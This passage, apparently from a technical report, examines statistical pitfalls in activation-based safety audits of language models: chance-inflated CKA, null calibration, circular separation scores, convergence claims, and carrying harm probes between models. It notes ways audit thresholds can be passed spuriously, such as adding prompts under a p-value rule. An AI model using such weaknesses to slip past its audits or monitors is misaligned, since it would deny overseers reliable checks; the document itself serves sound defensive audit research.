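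### Why wider activations raise CKA

Two unrelated models should have a similarity of zero, but CKA is positive for any finite number of inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calculate the size of this effect for independent coordinates with a variance of 1. Dividing *X*ᵀ*Y* by *n* − 1 gives the covariance between each coordinate of one model and each coordinate of the other. These covariances are zero on average, but each has an expected square of 1/(*n* − 1). There are *d*<sub>x</sub>·*d*<sub>y</sub> of them, so their squares add up to about

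*d*<sub>x</sub>·*d*<sub>y</sub> / (*n* − 1)

With 1,024 inputs and two models of width 4,096, the numerator of CKA is about 16,400. For Gaussian data, the denominator on the same scale is about 20,500, so two unrelated models score 0.80. In general, when both models have width *d* and are compared on *n* inputs, the chance score is about *d*/(*n* + *d*).

The chance level for neighbour overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1), because each neighbour in one list has that probability of appearing in the other. It does not depend on width. With *k* = 10 neighbours and *n* = 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.01.

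| Width of both models | Chance CKA, 1,024 inputs | Chance CKA, 100,000 inputs | Chance overlap, 1,024 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) reproduces a formula for the chance score between models of different widths, which is the geometric mean of the two models' chance scores. A model of width 1,024 and one of width 4,096 would therefore score about 0.63 by chance. The paper also compares image-recognition networks with magnetic recordings of people's brains as they looked at pictures. CKA was equally high whether the recordings were matched to the right pictures or shuffled.

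Width also inflates CKA scores when two models really are similar. Suppose two models are similar enough that their CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs. Under the same Gaussian assumptions, 1,024 inputs give a score of about 0.63 at width 1,024, 0.85 at width 4,096 and 0.92 at width 8,192. Gröger and colleagues prove that the measured score approaches 1 as width grows, whatever the true value.

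### Width and effective dimension

These figures assume that activations vary equally in every direction, which real activations don't. The usual measure of how many directions matter is the participation ratio,

*D* = (Σ λ<sub>i</sub>)² / Σ λ<sub>i</sub>²

where λ<sub>i</sub> is the variance along the *i*-th principal direction. As Oskin (2026) explains in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, this effective dimension equals the width if all directions vary equally, and 1 if all the variation lies along one line. In small models with a width of 768, Oskin found an effective dimension of roughly 10 to 25 in the middle layers and 70 or more at the last.

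The chance level of CKA is then about *D*/(*n* + *D*) for *n* inputs, with the effective dimension *D* in place of the width. At *D* = 50, it is 0.05 with 1,024 inputs and 0.33 with 100. The correction can therefore be minor for a language model tested on thousands of varied prompts, but it matters more when there are few inputs.

A correction based on width alone could adjust scores in the wrong direction. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) split the activations of 18 language models into parts and measured the effective dimension of each. The largest part had an effective dimension of 36 in Llama 70B, which is 8,192 wide, and 65 in GPT-OSS 120B, which is 2,880 wide. If an auditor compared only this part across 100 inputs, the chance level would be 0.26 for two models like Llama 70B and 0.39 for two like GPT-OSS 120B. The choice of prompts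 also affected effective dimension. In the part that varied most between prompts, it averaged about 4 on questions with one-word answers and 14 on story openings.

Other networks do show an effect of width. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) reports that a related effective dimension rose from 3.9 to 9.5 as the width of small Llama-style models grew from 512 to 3,072. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models on 1,024 images and found that the score needed to beat chance rose with the models' combined width, with a correlation of 0.88. The width listed in a model's specifications is still a poor guide to the chance level, so an auditor has to measure that level for each model and test set.

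### Taking the best of many layers

Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers often compare every pair and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 pairs, while two with 80 layers give 6,400. The more pairs there are, the higher the best score is likely to be by chance. If a single pair's chance scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ and large deviations are rare enough, the expected best of *M* pairs is at most

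μ + *C*·σ·√(log *M*)

where *C* is a constant. For independent, bell-shaped scores, the best of 1,024 pairs averages 3.2 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 6,400 averages 3.7. The real gap is usually smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other. It also matters less when σ is small, as it is with many inputs.

Depth adds to the effect of width. Each pair of layers already scores above zero by chance, and the search tends to pick pairs where that chance score is high. Testing each pair separately at the 5% level would still let about 51 of 1,024 unrelated pairs pass by chance.

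### Null calibration

Null calibration measures the chance level directly. Gröger and colleagues give a procedure that works for any similarity score:

1. Run both models on the same inputs and compute the score *s* that the audit will report, including any search for the best layers.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model's activations, so that each input in the first model is paired with a random input in the second. Use the same shuffle at every layer.
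3. Repeat the whole calculation on the shuffled data, including the layer search.
4. Do this 200 times and sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the real one. For a 5% level, the cutoff *t* is the 191st smallest of the 201 scores.
5. Report (*s* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), or zero if *s* is below *t*.

The corrected score is 0 at the cutoff and 1 for perfect similarity. The shuffle changes only which inputs the auditor pairs, so rotating a model's activations doesn't affect the calibration of CKA or neighbour overlap.

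This correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose a wide model has a raw score of 0.85 against the reference model and a null cutoff of 0.80, while a narrower model has a raw score of 0.70 and a cutoff of 0.50. The calibrated scores are 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 for the wide model and 0.20/0.50 = 0.40 for the narrow one. A raw-score threshold of 0.75 would pass the wide model and fail the narrow one, although the narrow one exceeds its null cutoff by more.

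The Gaussian example above gives some support for the formula. A true CKA of 0.25 appeared as 0.63, 0.85 or 0.92, depending on width, and using the average chance score as *t* brings all three back to 0.25. The 5% cutoff is slightly above that average, so actual calibrated scores are a little lower.

Gröger and colleagues tested the procedure on synthetic data with 128 to 4,096 inputs and widths from 128 to 2,048, using 200 shuffles and a 5% significance level. Raw CKA between unrelated data sets rose with the ratio of width to inputs, while the calibrated score stayed at zero, even when extreme values were more common than in a normal distribution. The false alarm rate stayed at or below 5%, and the detection rate rose quickly with the amount of shared structure. In a separate test of unrelated models with 2 to 128 layers each, the best raw score rose with depth, but the calibrated one did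 not. When the researchers instead calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, the score still drifted upward.

For linear CKA, 200 shuffles took only 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card. A later study, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), uses the same procedure, including the single shuffle for all layers. Gröger and colleagues designed the procedure to re-examine evidence that models converge, and much of that evidence weakened once they calibrated CKA.

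Dividing by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores, as in a z-score, is less reliable. Gröger and colleagues found that it distorted results when the shuffled scores were skewed, which happens when CKA is close to its maximum. If the rule instead uses the p-value, the probability of scoring this high by chance, a developer could pass by testing on more prompts, because even a tiny similarity becomes statistically significant with enough inputs.

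### Alternatives to shuffling

CKA has an older correction, a debiased version that leaves out comparisons of each input with itself, which produce much of the chance score. Murphy and colleagues compared random tables with 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose as they added columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used the debiased version with 25,000 inputs and widths of 1,024 to 2,048, and shuffled pairs scored at most 0.00054. With that many inputs and one chosen pair of layers, shuffling is mainly useful for checking that the code works.

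Debiasing still leaves some error because CKA is a ratio, and correcting the numerator and denominator separately doesn't fully correct the ratio. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that no unbiased estimate of CKA exists. It also argues that finding an empirical zero point doesn't remove the bias from sampling only some inputs or coordinates. It proposes instead a distance between the two models whose square does have an unbiased estimate. But this distance omits the division that makes CKA independent of scale. Multiplying both models' activations by 10 multiplies the distance by 100, so an auditor would first need to put every model on a common scale.

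Sampling coordinates can also lower the score, which matters if a developer gives auditors only part of each activation. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), a common correction for the number of inputs underestimates CKA when coordinates are sampled, and more so when the effective dimension is high. With an effective dimension of 50 in both models and 100 sampled coordinates from each, the paper's formula implies that the corrected score is about a third too low. Shuffling doesn't reveal this error, because unrelated data still score near zero.

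### Separation scores from pure noise

The separation score has a similar problem when an auditor uses the same requests to find the concept direction and to measure how well it works. Suppose a model doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless requests at all, and its activations are Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 in each of *D* directions. The average of *n* requests then has a variance of 1/*n* in each direction, and the difference between the two groups' averages has a variance of 2/*n*. Across all *D* directions, that difference has a length of about

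√(2*D*/*n*)

The auditor uses this accidental difference as the concept direction, so the distance between the groups along that direction is the full length of the difference. The typical spread within a group is still about 1, so the separation score is √(2*D*/*n*). If some directions vary more than others, the formula still holds approximately when *D* is the effective dimension.

With *D* = 100 and 16 requests per group, the chance score is 3.5, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.99 even though the model represents no difference between the groups. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that passes models scoring above 3.5. The scanner takes its direction, layer and score from the same 16 pairs of prompts, and Messenger reports that the scores are biased upward.

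This calculation is idealised and is not an estimate for any particular scanner. Real activations may have fewer effective dimensions, and at *D* = 25 the chance score falls to 1.8. Matched pairs such as "How do I build an explosive device?" and "How do I build a birdhouse?" share most of their wording, so much of the noise cancels in the difference. By contrast, choosing the best of several layers raises the score.

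Statisticians call this mistake circular analysis or double dipping, and *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists it among the errors reviewers should look for. The remedy is to choose the layer and direction on one set of requests and compute the score on another. A direction that separated the groups in the first set only by chance will show zero separation, on average, in the second.

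Held-out requests don't make the score independent of sample size, though. With few examples, the auditor's direction is a noisy version of the real one, so it separates new requests less well. This table gives approximate scores for *D* = 100, first for a model with no real separation and then for one whose true separation is 2:

| Requests per group | No real separation, same requests | True separation of 2, same requests | True separation of 2, held-out requests |
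|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A rule that requires a held-out score of 1.5 would fail this model with 16 requests per group and pass it with 100. The rule therefore has to specify the number of requests per group, and that number must be large enough for the models with the highest effective dimension.

An auditor with too few requests to hold any back can shuffle the labels "harmful" and "harmless" and repeat the whole calculation. For matched pairs, the natural way to do this is to swap the labels at random within each pair. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does the equivalent by flipping the sign of each pair's difference. Shuffling also works for other measures of the gap between groups. *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (2026) recommends it for the earth mover's distance,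 which is also too high in small samples.

Each shuffle must include finding a new direction or training a new probe. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reports simulations of a test for whether a model had seen benchmark questions during training. Resampling the questions but keeping the trained probe raised false alarms in up to 9% of cases, compared with 2% for shuffling the labels and retraining. The number of examples must also match, because estimating the baseline from half as many tripled the error rate.

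### A common zero without a common unit

In the equation *x* = *a* + *b*·*q*, calibration corrects for *a*, the score a model gets when the property is absent. It does not make *b*, the rise in score per unit of the property, equal across models.

Subtracting the average chance score from the separation score sets chance level to zero for every model, but the same true separation can still give different corrected scores. Suppose two models both have a true separation of 2, but one has an effective dimension of 25 and the other 100. Measured on the 16 requests per group that defined the direction, their raw scores are about 2.67 and 4.06. Subtracting the average chance scores of 1.77 and 3.54 leaves 0.90 and 0.53, so the first model's corrected score is about 1.7 times the second's.

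Calibration works better for CKA because CKA has a maximum, so both ends of the scale are fixed. Scores between those ends could be checked in the Gaussian example, where the true value was known, but real models have no known true value. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that representational similarity has no ground-truth scale. A calibrated score of 0.4 against a safe reference model shows more similarity than chance would produce, but how much of the reference model's safety comes with that similarity has to be tested separately.

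Shuffling also assumes that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that any pairing would be equally likely if the models were unrelated. Related prompts break this assumption. One of Guda's prompt sets contains 14 questions in 16 wordings each. If wordings of the same question produce similar activations, the 224 prompts carry little more information than 14 independent ones, and shuffling them one by one makes the chance level look too low. An auditor should instead shuffle whole questions, keeping the wordings of each question together.

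Shuffled labels can't correct for carelessly chosen test material either. If the harmful requests are longer than the harmless ones, a probe can separate them by length and easily beat the shuffled baseline. Braun's procedure similarly rejects one comparison because the two sets of questions came from different periods and so differed in topic and vocabulary.

A baseline estimated from data has its own error. To correct for superficial differences between two sets of questions, Braun subtracted a baseline computed from a random split of the data. In four audits of deliberately contaminated models, this baseline varied across repeated splits 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the shuffled scores did. When Braun included this uncertainty, the p-value of the only result that had looked significant rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

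## Judging the claim that models converge on the same representations

Calibration gives every model the same zero, but the unit still differs between models. This would matter less if capable models all had the same internal representation, because a distance of 3 would then mean the same thing in each of them. Some researchers argue that models are converging on such a shared representation.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

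*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different data and for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. By analogy, images and texts are shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either should recover that world.

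Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. First, fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so general-purpose training narrows the choice. Second, if a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it, whatever its architecture. Third, deep networks tend to find simple solutions among the many that fit their data, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with network size.

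They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world of separate events, where each event has exactly one picture and one caption. A network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, the inner product of its vectors for observations *a* and *b* becomes

log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) · P(*b*)) ] + constant

The first term measures how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. If they occur together eight times as often, the term is log 8, or about 2.1. Pictures and captions match one to one, so these probabilities are the same for both, and a vision network and a language network learn the same inner products apart from the constant. The constant cancels when inner products are converted to distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore reads the hypothesis as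 a claim that models agree on all distances. If they did, the gap between harmful and harmless requests would be the same size in every model, and one cutoff could work.

The experiments support a much weaker claim, that better-performing models represent data more alike. Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that the models that solved more benchmark tasks represented images more alike. They then gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured what fraction of its nearest neighbours each image shared with its caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. But the highest overlap was only about 0.16 out of 1. This means that an image and its caption shared one or two of their ten nearest neighbours on average, compared with 0.1 by chance among the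 1,024 pairs in the test. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" lists other limits too. A picture cannot easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description of a solar eclipse leaves out much of what an observer sees, so models that learn from different kinds of data may never fully agree. More detailed captions did increase the overlap between image and text models. Robotics shows less convergence so far, and specialised systems may find shortcuts that have little to do with a general model of the world. Some convergence may also arise because researchers favour similar designs and hardware.

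*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the explanation. It argues that representations could not converge to a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not itself a representation. For an auditor, the exact form of the claim matters more than this dispute. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis as convergence "up to some transform", and such transforms can include shifts, rotations and changes of scale. A shift changes the intercept *a* in the equation *x* = *a* + *b*·*q*, and a change of scale changes the slope *b*. The hypothesis could therefore be true in this form even if every model needed its own cutoff.

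### Translation and linear structure

If two models have the same structure up to a simple transform, it should be possible to find the transform without examples of matching inputs. Huh and colleagues expected this, and Jha and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could translate text embeddings (vectors that summarise whole texts) between models without paired data. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as cycle consistency, meaning that a vector translated into the other model's space and back should return to the original. It also cites work that maps one independently trained image-and-text model to another with just a rotation or reflection, but objects that much of this evidence comes from restricted settings, such as image collections with only 100 categories.

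Successful translation between two models shows that they contain similar information in a similar arrangement, but their numbers may still differ before translation. If the translation doubles every length, a cutoff of 3 in the first model becomes 6 in the second. Translation might help an auditor convert a threshold, but the need for it is a reason not to use the same number for every model.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of what models share. They assume that each input has a small number of attributes and that a model represents the input roughly as

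activation = sum over its attributes of (strength × direction) + noise

Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea that every model represents a given input with the same list of attributes, but with its own strengths, directions and noise. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a combination of a few learned features. These features often matched across models better than the original activations did. Subtracting each model's average activation and scaling the vectors to length 1 also consistently raised the agreement between models.

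This is good evidence that models share structure, but poor evidence that they can share a threshold. Suppose two models both represent "illegal entry" in a request about a neighbour's flat, one with a strength of 0.2 and the other with 0.6. A cutoff of 0.4 would flag the request only in the second model. The raw values to which a cutoff is applied also include the averages and lengths that Bangachev and colleagues had to remove.

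### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the vision-language experiment with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which gives 204 pairs, on 1,024 images with captions. For each pair they took the best score over all combinations of layers and calibrated it against shuffled data. They then asked how strongly the scores rose with the capability of the language model:

| Similarity score | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
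|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Procrustes measures how closely two sets of points match after the best rotation. Calibrating it took a lot of computation, so its row covers only 48 pairs, with four vision models from one family. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both global and local scores, but the growth of global similarity with capability mostly disappeared. Gröger and colleagues therefore replaced the platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the whole geometry.

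The 204 pairs include only 12 language models, from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, so the correlations are less precise than they would be with 204 independent pairs. The calibration may also have removed too much similarity. Chance levels for CKA differ between layers, and Shi and colleagues argue that when an auditor calibrates the best score over all layers, the layer pair with the highest chance level tends to set the null cutoff, even if the best score came from a different pair.

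For example, suppose a small model's best CKA with some vision model is 0.30 and a large model's is 0.34. If the highest chance level anywhere in the small model is 0.05 and in the large model is 0.15, calibrating against those levels gives 0.26 and 0.22, so the large model now looks less similar. If the layers that produced the best scores both have a chance level of 0.03, calibrating at those layers gives 0.28 and 0.32, which keeps the original order. Shi and colleagues found a reversal like the first one in the first LLaMA family, where calibration changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the language model, the trend kept its sign after calibration. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

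Their account doesn't obviously explain the result for debiased CKA in the second row of the table. This metric has a chance level of zero at every layer, and by their formula its standard deviation under shuffling is only about 0.0014 with 1,024 inputs. Calibration should therefore hardly affect it, yet its correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01.

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models agree on the exact distances between close neighbours. They used a version of CKA that converts the distance *d* between two inputs into a similarity of exp(−*d*²/2*σ*²), so that a small *σ* makes only very close inputs count. At *σ* = 0.1, most pairs of models agreed no more than expected by chance. But this *σ* may be too small to detect agreement. Koepke and colleagues report that on the same kind of test set, an image's nearest neighbour has an average cosine similarity of 0.80 in one vision model.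 For vectors of length 1, that means *d*² = 0.40, which gives a similarity of e⁻²⁰, or about two billionths. Almost every pair of inputs then counts as unrelated in both models, which leaves little to compare.

### Shared relations and shared distances

A fairer test would keep the same pairs of inputs and gradually require closer agreement on their distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* does this with the same 204 model pairs. It objects that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways at once, since neighbour overlap is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA is global and depends on it. It therefore separates local from global scale, and relational structure (which inputs belong together) from metric geometry (how far apart they are).

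Its global measure of relational structure is a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. A program builds the tree by going through all pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and linking each pair that isn't yet connected, even indirectly. For *n* inputs the tree has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common, regardless of the links' lengths.

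To bring distances back in, the study gives each shared neighbour or link a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = exp(−|log *d*<sub>X</sub> − log *d*<sub>Y</sub>| / *τ*)

Here *d*<sub>X</sub> and *d*<sub>Y</sub> are the distances in the two models, each divided by the 90th percentile of that model's distances. A smaller *τ* makes the comparison stricter. If the two distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at *τ* = 1, 0.39 at *τ* = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 at *τ* = 0.01.

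When distances did not have to match, both neighbour overlap and spanning-tree overlap generally rose with model size after calibration. Average neighbour overlap fell to 86% of its value without the distance requirement at *τ* = 1, and to 39% at *τ* = 0.1. For spanning trees, the figures were 83% and 35%. If every mismatch were equal, the neighbour figures would correspond to distances that differ by roughly 10% to 17%. These differences remain after the study scaled every activation to length 1 and gave each model's distances a common reference point. Raw activations differ far more between model families.

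Scores have to fall as *τ* shrinks, so the better evidence is whether larger models still agree more. This table gives the average rank correlation between model size and calibrated similarity within each family:

| | Relations only | *τ* = 1 | *τ* = 0.1 | *τ* = 0.01 | *τ* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model size, neighbours | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Language-model size, trees | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
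| Vision-model size, neighbours | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Vision-model size, trees | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.17 |

We can learn little from the last column, because at that setting a mismatch of 0.01% removes most of the weight and the remaining scores are tiny. The more moderate settings are informative. For neighbours, requiring distances to agree to within about 10% is enough to cut the correlation with language-model size from 0.91 to 0.38. The trend weakens more slowly for vision models. The same general pattern appeared with video and text, and with cosine similarities instead of distances.

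The claim that relations converge globally is weaker than it looks. Every spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, because the input is still unconnected when the program reaches that link. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links make up about 88% of the links that vision and language models share. Spanning-tree overlap therefore mostly measures nearest-neighbour overlap, which may explain why the two scores have a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs. The remaining links, which connect separate groups, matched more often than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they match more often as size increases.

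### How models can agree on order but not on distance

Shi and colleagues also prove that training can produce this pattern. In their example, two networks learn from the same kind of data by contrasting related and unrelated pairs, but they use different standard loss functions. With enough data, a squared distance *D* in the first network becomes

2(1 − e^(−*D*/2*t*))

in the second, where *t* is the temperature, a setting of the first network's loss function. The formula always rises with *D*, so the two networks agree perfectly on which distances are larger, and hence on every neighbour and every spanning tree.

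The same cutoff can still give different results for the two networks. With *t* = 0.5, a squared distance of 0.8 in the first network is 1.10 in the second, so a rule that requires at least 1 fails the first and passes the second. Changing the unit would not fix this, because small distances grow (0.5 becomes 0.79) while large ones shrink (2 becomes 1.73). More training data doesn't help either, since it only brings each network closer to its own limit. Even with the same loss function, a developer who halves the temperature halves every squared distance.

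Shi and colleagues also studied two runs of the same linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its inputs and reconstructs them. Even when the runs differ only in their random starting weights, their distances generally disagree, however much data they are trained on. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes the disagreement. The proofs cover small theoretical models, and Shi and colleagues report that several predictions failed in trained networks that didn't meet the assumptions. The proofs show that models can share an order without sharing distances, but they don't establish how far apart two commercial language models will be.

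### Larger samples and newer models

With only 1,024 Wikipedia images, an image's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of candidate neighbours to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. If the small set contains only one other car, both models may match a car to it. In the large set, the vision model can match the car to another in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make.

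The score falls partly because what it measures changes as the set grows. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, but ten out of 15 million are the nearest 0.00007%. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% at every set size, the overlap stayed stable. Shi and colleagues make the same point about scale. This change can't explain the whole fall, though, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large sets. Vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

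The trend with capability also looks weaker in newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, many of them more recent than those in the original study. When they measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted the newer models' similarity to vision models less accurately than the average of those similarities did. The trend partly held when they measured capability by text prediction or by an older common-sense test. Excluding models trained further after pretraining didn't change the result.

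Audits of language models compare them with one another, so agreement between language models is more relevant here than their agreement with vision models. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models descriptions of images and compared how each model ranked the distances between images of the same category. The rank correlations between models from different families were 0.94 to 0.98, far higher than any between vision and language models. Some of this agreement may come from the wording, since all six models read identical text. Rank correlation also measures only agreement on order, so it can be 1 under any stretching of the distances that keeps their order, including the one in the formula above.

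### What a cutoff could inherit from convergence

A cutoff on an activation score tests how far a request lies along a direction, or how far apart two groups are. Models agree less on these distances than on which inputs belong together, so convergence gives little support to a fixed cutoff on raw projections or distances. The separation score divides out a common scale, but it still depends on how large the distances between groups are relative to those within groups. This can differ between two models if their distances are related nonlinearly.

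Agreement on neighbours doesn't guarantee a similar separation score either. Suppose six requests lie on a line in three close pairs, one harmless and two harmful. In the first model, the harmless pair is at 0 and 1, and the harmful pairs are at 10 and 11 and at 20 and 21. In the second, the harmless pair has swapped places with the harmful pair at 10 and 11. Each request has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap is perfect when only one neighbour is counted. But the first model separates harmful from harmless requests completely, while in the second both groups average 10.5, so the separation score is zero.

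A defender of uniform thresholds could build the metric from neighbours. An auditor could keep a fixed set of labelled requests, find the ten closest to a new request, and score the new request by the share of those ten that are harmful. The score runs from 0 to 1 in every model, and it doesn't change under rotation, uniform rescaling, or any other distortion of the activations that preserves the order of distances. If requests have the same neighbours in every model, a cutoff of 0.6 should work similarly in all of them.

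A threshold could most plausibly benefit from convergence if it applied to the share of a request's nearest neighbours that are labelled harmful, but current levels of agreement between models are too low to take that benefit for granted. With an overlap of 0.5, two language models share five of a request's ten nearest neighbours. Suppose four of those five are harmful, and of the other five, three are harmful in one model and one in the other. The scores are then 0.7 and 0.5, so a threshold of 0.6 flags the request only in the first model. Clear cases should usually come out the same way in both models, because different neighbours often have the same label. Results for borderline requests depend more on fine detail. The auditor would also have to use the same labelled set for every model, because ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger set. None of the convergence studies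 tests a harm score of this kind, so its error rates across models are unknown.

An auditor could instead rank requests within each model and flag any that scores above 95% of a fixed set of harmless ones. This rule would flag 5% of that set in every model, even if the models had nothing in common, because it in effect sets a separate cutoff for each.

The inputs in these studies also differ from those in a safety audit, because the studies average over Wikipedia captions, everyday photographs, videos and common words. If 1% of a test set concerned a dangerous subject and two models shared no neighbours at all on that part, an overlap of 0.60 elsewhere would fall only to 0.594 overall. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agree less about rarer words. Their results suggest noise proportional to 1/√*f*, where *f* is a word's frequency, so a word that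 is 100 times rarer would have ten times as much noise. Rare safety concepts, such as a technical term for a nerve agent or an unusual form of deception, may therefore be among those that models represent least alike. Developers may also remove dangerous material from their training data to different degrees, which would make some of these terms even rarer in some models' data than in others'.

Later training can also make models' representations less similar. Huh and colleagues found that the representations of CLIP, a vision model trained on captioned images, became less similar to those of language models after further training to classify images. Safety training differs between developers and directly changes how models handle harmful requests, so it could similarly reduce agreement on the concepts an audit measures.

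Even high similarity on the right requests wouldn't show what the models represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on covariance cannot solve the disjunction problem. For example, if harmful requests in a test set usually mention weapons, a direction could stand for harm, for weapons or for either one, and the activations would look much the same. Two models could then have very similar activations on the test set but differ on a harmful request that mentions no weapon. An auditor relying on convergence would have to measure it directly on safety requests, including ones that separate harm from the features that usually accompany it.

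## Carrying a probe or concept direction from one model to another

An auditor can test whether two models share a safety concept by training a probe on one and using it to score the other. If a probe for harm or deception works in both, the models share that concept, even if their average similarity on captions and photographs is low. An auditor who wanted one threshold for both models would naturally set it on that probe's score.

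### Why a probe doesn't fit a second model

A probe trained on Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights, so it doesn't fit Gemma 3 12B, whose activations have 3,840 numbers. Equal widths wouldn't solve the problem, because each model has its own coordinates. If harm is represented along coordinate 1 in model A and coordinate 2 in model B, a probe with weights (1, 0) detects harm in A but measures something unrelated in B.

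Models also differ in the scale of their coordinates. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the average variance of a coordinate within one class of texts was about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B. The typical spread, which is the square root of the variance, was therefore more than 600 times larger in Gemma.

Probes can transfer between models with a common ancestor, because further training starts from the same coordinates. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, not yet tuned for chat, and applied each probe unchanged to two successors: the developer's chat model and a version fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The further training had rotated the direction pointing from harmless to harmful requests by 17° to 35°, but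 the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

The old probes lost less separation than a simple calculation predicts. If both groups form round clouds of equal size and the direction turns by an angle θ, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation. For the reasoning models, this fraction is 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the turn was probably in directions that hardly affect the score because the probe gives them little weight.

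The cutoff transferred less well than the ranking. Tsatsos also tested the probes on benign requests that sound harmful, using the default cutoff of an estimated 50% probability of harm. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of these requests in the base models and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models.

### Fitting a linear map

For unrelated models, an auditor can run the same texts through both and learn to predict one model's activations from the other's. To use model A's probe on model B, the auditor finds a matrix *M* and an offset *b* that minimize

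Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖*h*<sub>A</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) − *M* *h*<sub>B</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) − *b*‖² + *ρ*‖*M*‖²

Here *h*<sub>A</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) and *h*<sub>B</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) are the two models' activations on text *i*, and *ρ* sets a penalty on large entries in *M*. This is ridge regression. If *w* holds the probe's weights in A, the score predicted from B's activation is

*w*ᵀ(*M* *h*<sub>B</sub> + *b*) = (*M*ᵀ*w*)ᵀ*h*<sub>B</sub> + *w*ᵀ*b*

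so the carried probe has weights *M*ᵀ*w*. Steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, need the map from A to B instead. The distinction matters in practice: probes carried into Gemma as if they were steering vectors performed close to chance.

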